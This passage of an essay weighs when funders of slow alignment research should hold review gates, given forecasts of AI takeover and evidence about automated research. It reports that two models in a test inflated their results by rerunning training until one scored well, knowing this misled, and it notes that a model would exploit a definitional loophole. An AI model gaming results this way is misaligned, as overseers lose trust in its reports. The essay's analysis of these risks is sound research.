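One commenter on the note pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among many people than mathematics, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, but that once someone finds the right framework, a great many people could work in parallel to apply it and improve established metrics. Another commenter suggested that people might need the parallel work to discover which slow work matters. Someone else thought that a rough craft of alignment might be good enough for the first human-level systems, which could then help align their successors.

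Soares chose the 25-year figure only as an illustration. Taken literally, it would rule out every theory that isn't nearly finished. The more modest point is that money can't make a lag shorter than its slowest sequence of steps. A funder can ask a research group how long that sequence takes.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shortened its timelines in three updates this year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher",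 roughly an AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The main cause was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

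Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave a more cautious forecast than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

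Ord expects much more time but is very uncertain. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives his median as 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. In a July interview with Wiblin, he kept the same median but could not rule out such AI arriving in nine months. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening.

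OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can support either short or longer timelines. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI agents finished on their own doubled from 23% to 46%, but the agents still failed at more than half. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

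These forecasts lead to opposite decisions about the example bet. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so success would keep 80% of its value, or 160 million dollars, and the funder could still ignore the gate. If the deadline has an even chance of coming within a year, as the November forecast roughly implies, success is worth only 6 million dollars and the bet isn't worth making. A funder who gives the two views equal weight should value success at 83 million dollars now and, if the deadline has not arrived by the gate, at about 114 million dollars then. That funder should start the bet and stop it if it fails at the gate.

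Rapid changes in forecasts are also a problem. Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, success was worth about 46 million, just enough to justify starting the bet. By November the same bet was hopeless, though nothing about the research had changed. A funder who adjusted to every new forecast could start and cancel the same programme within a year. Funders would do better to choose two or three forecasters in advance, average their forecasts, and recalculate only at the gates.

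The forecasts also concern different events. Alignment research might continue for some months after a superhuman AI researcher arrived, perhaps much faster than before, so the arrival would not itself be the deadline.

### How much AI could shorten the lag

Many people expect AI to shorten the payoff lag, but it may also bring the deadline closer. If AI makes all research twice as fast, D halves and h doubles, so hD and the value of success stay the same. Research with a long lag benefits only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2, and AI makes alignment theory go three times as fast and AI development twice as fast. Success is then worth 103 million instead of 74 million. With the two speeds reversed, it is worth 45 million. The earlier example, in which halving the lag makes the bet worthwhile at 0.35, therefore holds only if the 0.35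 already allows for AI speeding up its own development.

The most striking evidence that theory might go faster comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Alignment theorists often need to prove or refute conjectures too, and a group that used to spend a year on one might now spend a week.

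There is also direct evidence from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, out of small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents never saw the test questions, and one test was hidden from them entirely. The best methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

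Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

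The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues say that it was not a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed, which was not true of scalable oversight.

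Resolution bets that theory will make such automation more useful. Its founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because AI can generate far more ideas than people can check, and theory helps to discard the bad ones. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 methods, of which 10 work. If an experiment passed every good method and 5% of the bad ones, about 60 would remain, including the 10 that work. Also applying a theoretical check with the same error rate would reduce the 60 to about 12 or 13 if its mistakes were independent of the experiment's, but would remove none if its mistakes were the same.

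### Where automated research has fallen short

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a new training method without help. They gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to improve on a strong existing method. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen that paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

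Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Newer models did better but still fell short of the human result, even though they seemed to have memorised the published method. This suggests that AI had difficulty carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

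*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a Princeton-led test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The reviewers found some of the agents' directions impressive, but the agents abandoned these after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, never substantially changed course again, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. A research group that behaved like this would fail at every gate. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results.

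OpenAI's researchers reported something similar, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Those working on pretraining credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Researchers in two other areas, including safety monitoring, still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

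Christiano has a broader argument for doing conceptual work now. He thinks that in scenarios where existing methods eventually fail, most current alignment work buys time, probably months or years but not decades. He expects people to be busy with urgent threats during that time, with little attention to spare. AI would speed up many things, but its conceptual research might still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. The research might also be hard to divide among many copies of an AI in a few months, and people might not understand an AI's solution to an unfamiliar problem soon enough to trust it. He concludes that extra time would help a lot but would not remove the need to prepare.

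Christiano might be wrong about the slop, since AI has improved quickly at nearly everything that people can measure. AI could also speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous, and develop better judgment much faster than people do. But that would also speed up AI development, so the lag would have to shrink by more than the time left does.

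### Why definitions gain less than proofs

AI has made the most progress on problems whose answers are easy to check. If a computer can verify a proof, an AI can try ten thousand approaches and discard the failures with almost no human effort. A reliable score works nearly as well, which is why ARC's contest suits AI entrants. But the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Owen and Bye both used scores, so a score alone was not enough. Chen and colleagues asked only for improvement on small models with obvious faults, and a separate program did the scoring. Owen and Bye asked for something original that beat a strong baseline, and the models wrote up the results themselves.

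No one can check a definition in the same way. People learn that a definition is good when it leads to useful theorems, often years later. Bernhard Riemann had already stated his hypothesis precisely, so Claude did not have to decide what was worth proving. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models lack the judgment of the best human researchers.

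The early version of ARC's matching sampling principle allowed an explanation to contain the right answer. An AI asked to prove that version would probably have used this loophole and produced a correct but useless proof. People had to notice the problem and change the statement.

AI could therefore shorten a five-year lag a great deal or very little. If three of the five years are spent on proofs, code and experiments, and two on finding the right concepts and persuading developers to use the result, making the first part ten times as fast cuts the lag to 2.3 years. At a rate of 0.35, success is then worth 89 million instead of 35 million. If only one year is spent on proofs, code and experiments, the lag falls to 4.1 years and success is worth 48 million, barely enough to justify starting. Even if AI did this part instantly, these figures would change little, because the other years would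 remain.

Automation also changes how much a funder learns from a result at a gate. Suppose AI assistance raises the chance of reaching the example bet's milestone from 80% to 95% for a viable programme, and from 30% to 60% for a dead one. Reaching the milestone then raises the estimated chance of viability to only 15%, instead of 23%. Missing it lowers the estimate to 1.4%, instead of 3%, because viable programmes would now rarely miss. A theorem that would have impressed a funder in 2024 may be weak evidence that a programme is viable in 2027, while failing to prove it with the latest models would be a bad sign.

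### Dropping work that pays off late

If the deadline is probably a year away and automation won't shorten the lag enough, a funder should move money and people to work that produces results sooner. The conventional project described earlier costs $6 million and has a 50% chance of producing a method worth $30 million. Without a discount, its expected gain is $9 million, compared with $12.6 million for the gated bet. At a discount rate of 0.35, and with a one-year lag for the conventional project, its expected gain is $4.6 million, while the gated bet has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

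This conclusion means holding a gate on existing grants now, because a review in December 2027 would be too late for someone who expects the deadline before then. The gate would test whether anything the group already has could reach developers within about six months. For new grants, a gate after three months would bring the example bet roughly to break-even at 0.35, but only if evidence could appear from the first month, which is unlikely in a theory group.

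The danger is that the forecast proves wrong after the specialists have left. Mowshowitz, who thinks fast progress quite likely, says a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Ord warns that people already working on AI safety may be betting too heavily on an early arrival. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their next best. But this guess depends on his own forecast. At a rate of 0.7, a success five years away would have to be worth more than 33 times as much as one available immediately.

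### Preparing work for AI to finish

Another response is for people to do the conceptual part now and leave the rest to AI. They would settle definitions, state conjectures, and build tests that future AI systems could work on. ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its research, and Resolution was founded partly on this idea.

Suppose a group needs 18 months to prepare a problem, and AI then needs six more months to finish it and get the result into use. At a rate of 0.35, the group's success would be worth 99 million if AI were certain to succeed at its part. If AI has only a 50% chance, the group's success is worth 50 million, which is still enough to justify starting the bet.

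The first gate should then come at about six months, which was the best of the time limits compared earlier when success is worth 50 million. The milestone should also change from a result to a problem that others can work on, with an exact statement, test cases, a baseline, and a program that checks answers. An outside judge could give all this to the best available AI model and ask it to satisfy the definition in the least useful way possible. If the model finds a loophole like the one in ARC's early principle, the group gets one chance to repair it. If nobody outside the group can make progress using only what the group has written down, the work is not ready to hand over. The group could also borrow a safeguard from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which agents had to finalize the description of each method before seeing its score.

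This plan requires AI that can finish the work, and whose results people can trust, before other AI becomes dangerous. Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the models are not scheming against them. The plan could also fail because automation works too well. If AI becomes good at choosing definitions soon after it becomes good at proofs, a human head start of 18 months might save only a few weeks.

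### Keeping work for a delay

Research that produces results late may be most useful if AI progress slows down. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and Christiano is now calling for one. At a rate of 0.35, a guaranteed two-year delay would double the value of success from 35 million to 70 million. With only a one in four chance of that delay, the value would be about 44 million, just above the 42.5 million needed to start.

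A funder who expects a delay can leave the first gate at 12 months, which is still the best of the earlier time limits when success is worth 70 million. The funder should check its reason for expecting a delay as well as the research, because otherwise the hope of a delay could justify continuing any programme indefinitely. If the case for the programme depends on an international pause, for example, the funder could require signs of serious negotiations by the first gate.

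A delay in AI development also has to be long enough for the research to pay off. Christiano thinks postponing uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard, even after dramatic evidence of danger, and is less likely than not to happen. Work that needs another ten years gains little from a two-year delay. A group that would need a long delay might do better to write up its methods and keep a small team that could grow again if a pause happened.

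ARC may soon have to choose between February and August 2027 for its first gate. In August, Christiano forecast that ARC might find out between those dates that it was failing. By November, he was warning that a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months, or between about May and November 2027. A gate in August 2027 could therefore come too late to move anyone to other work. If ARC plans for AI to finish the research, it should hold its first gate in February. It could reasonably wait until August only if it expects a pause.
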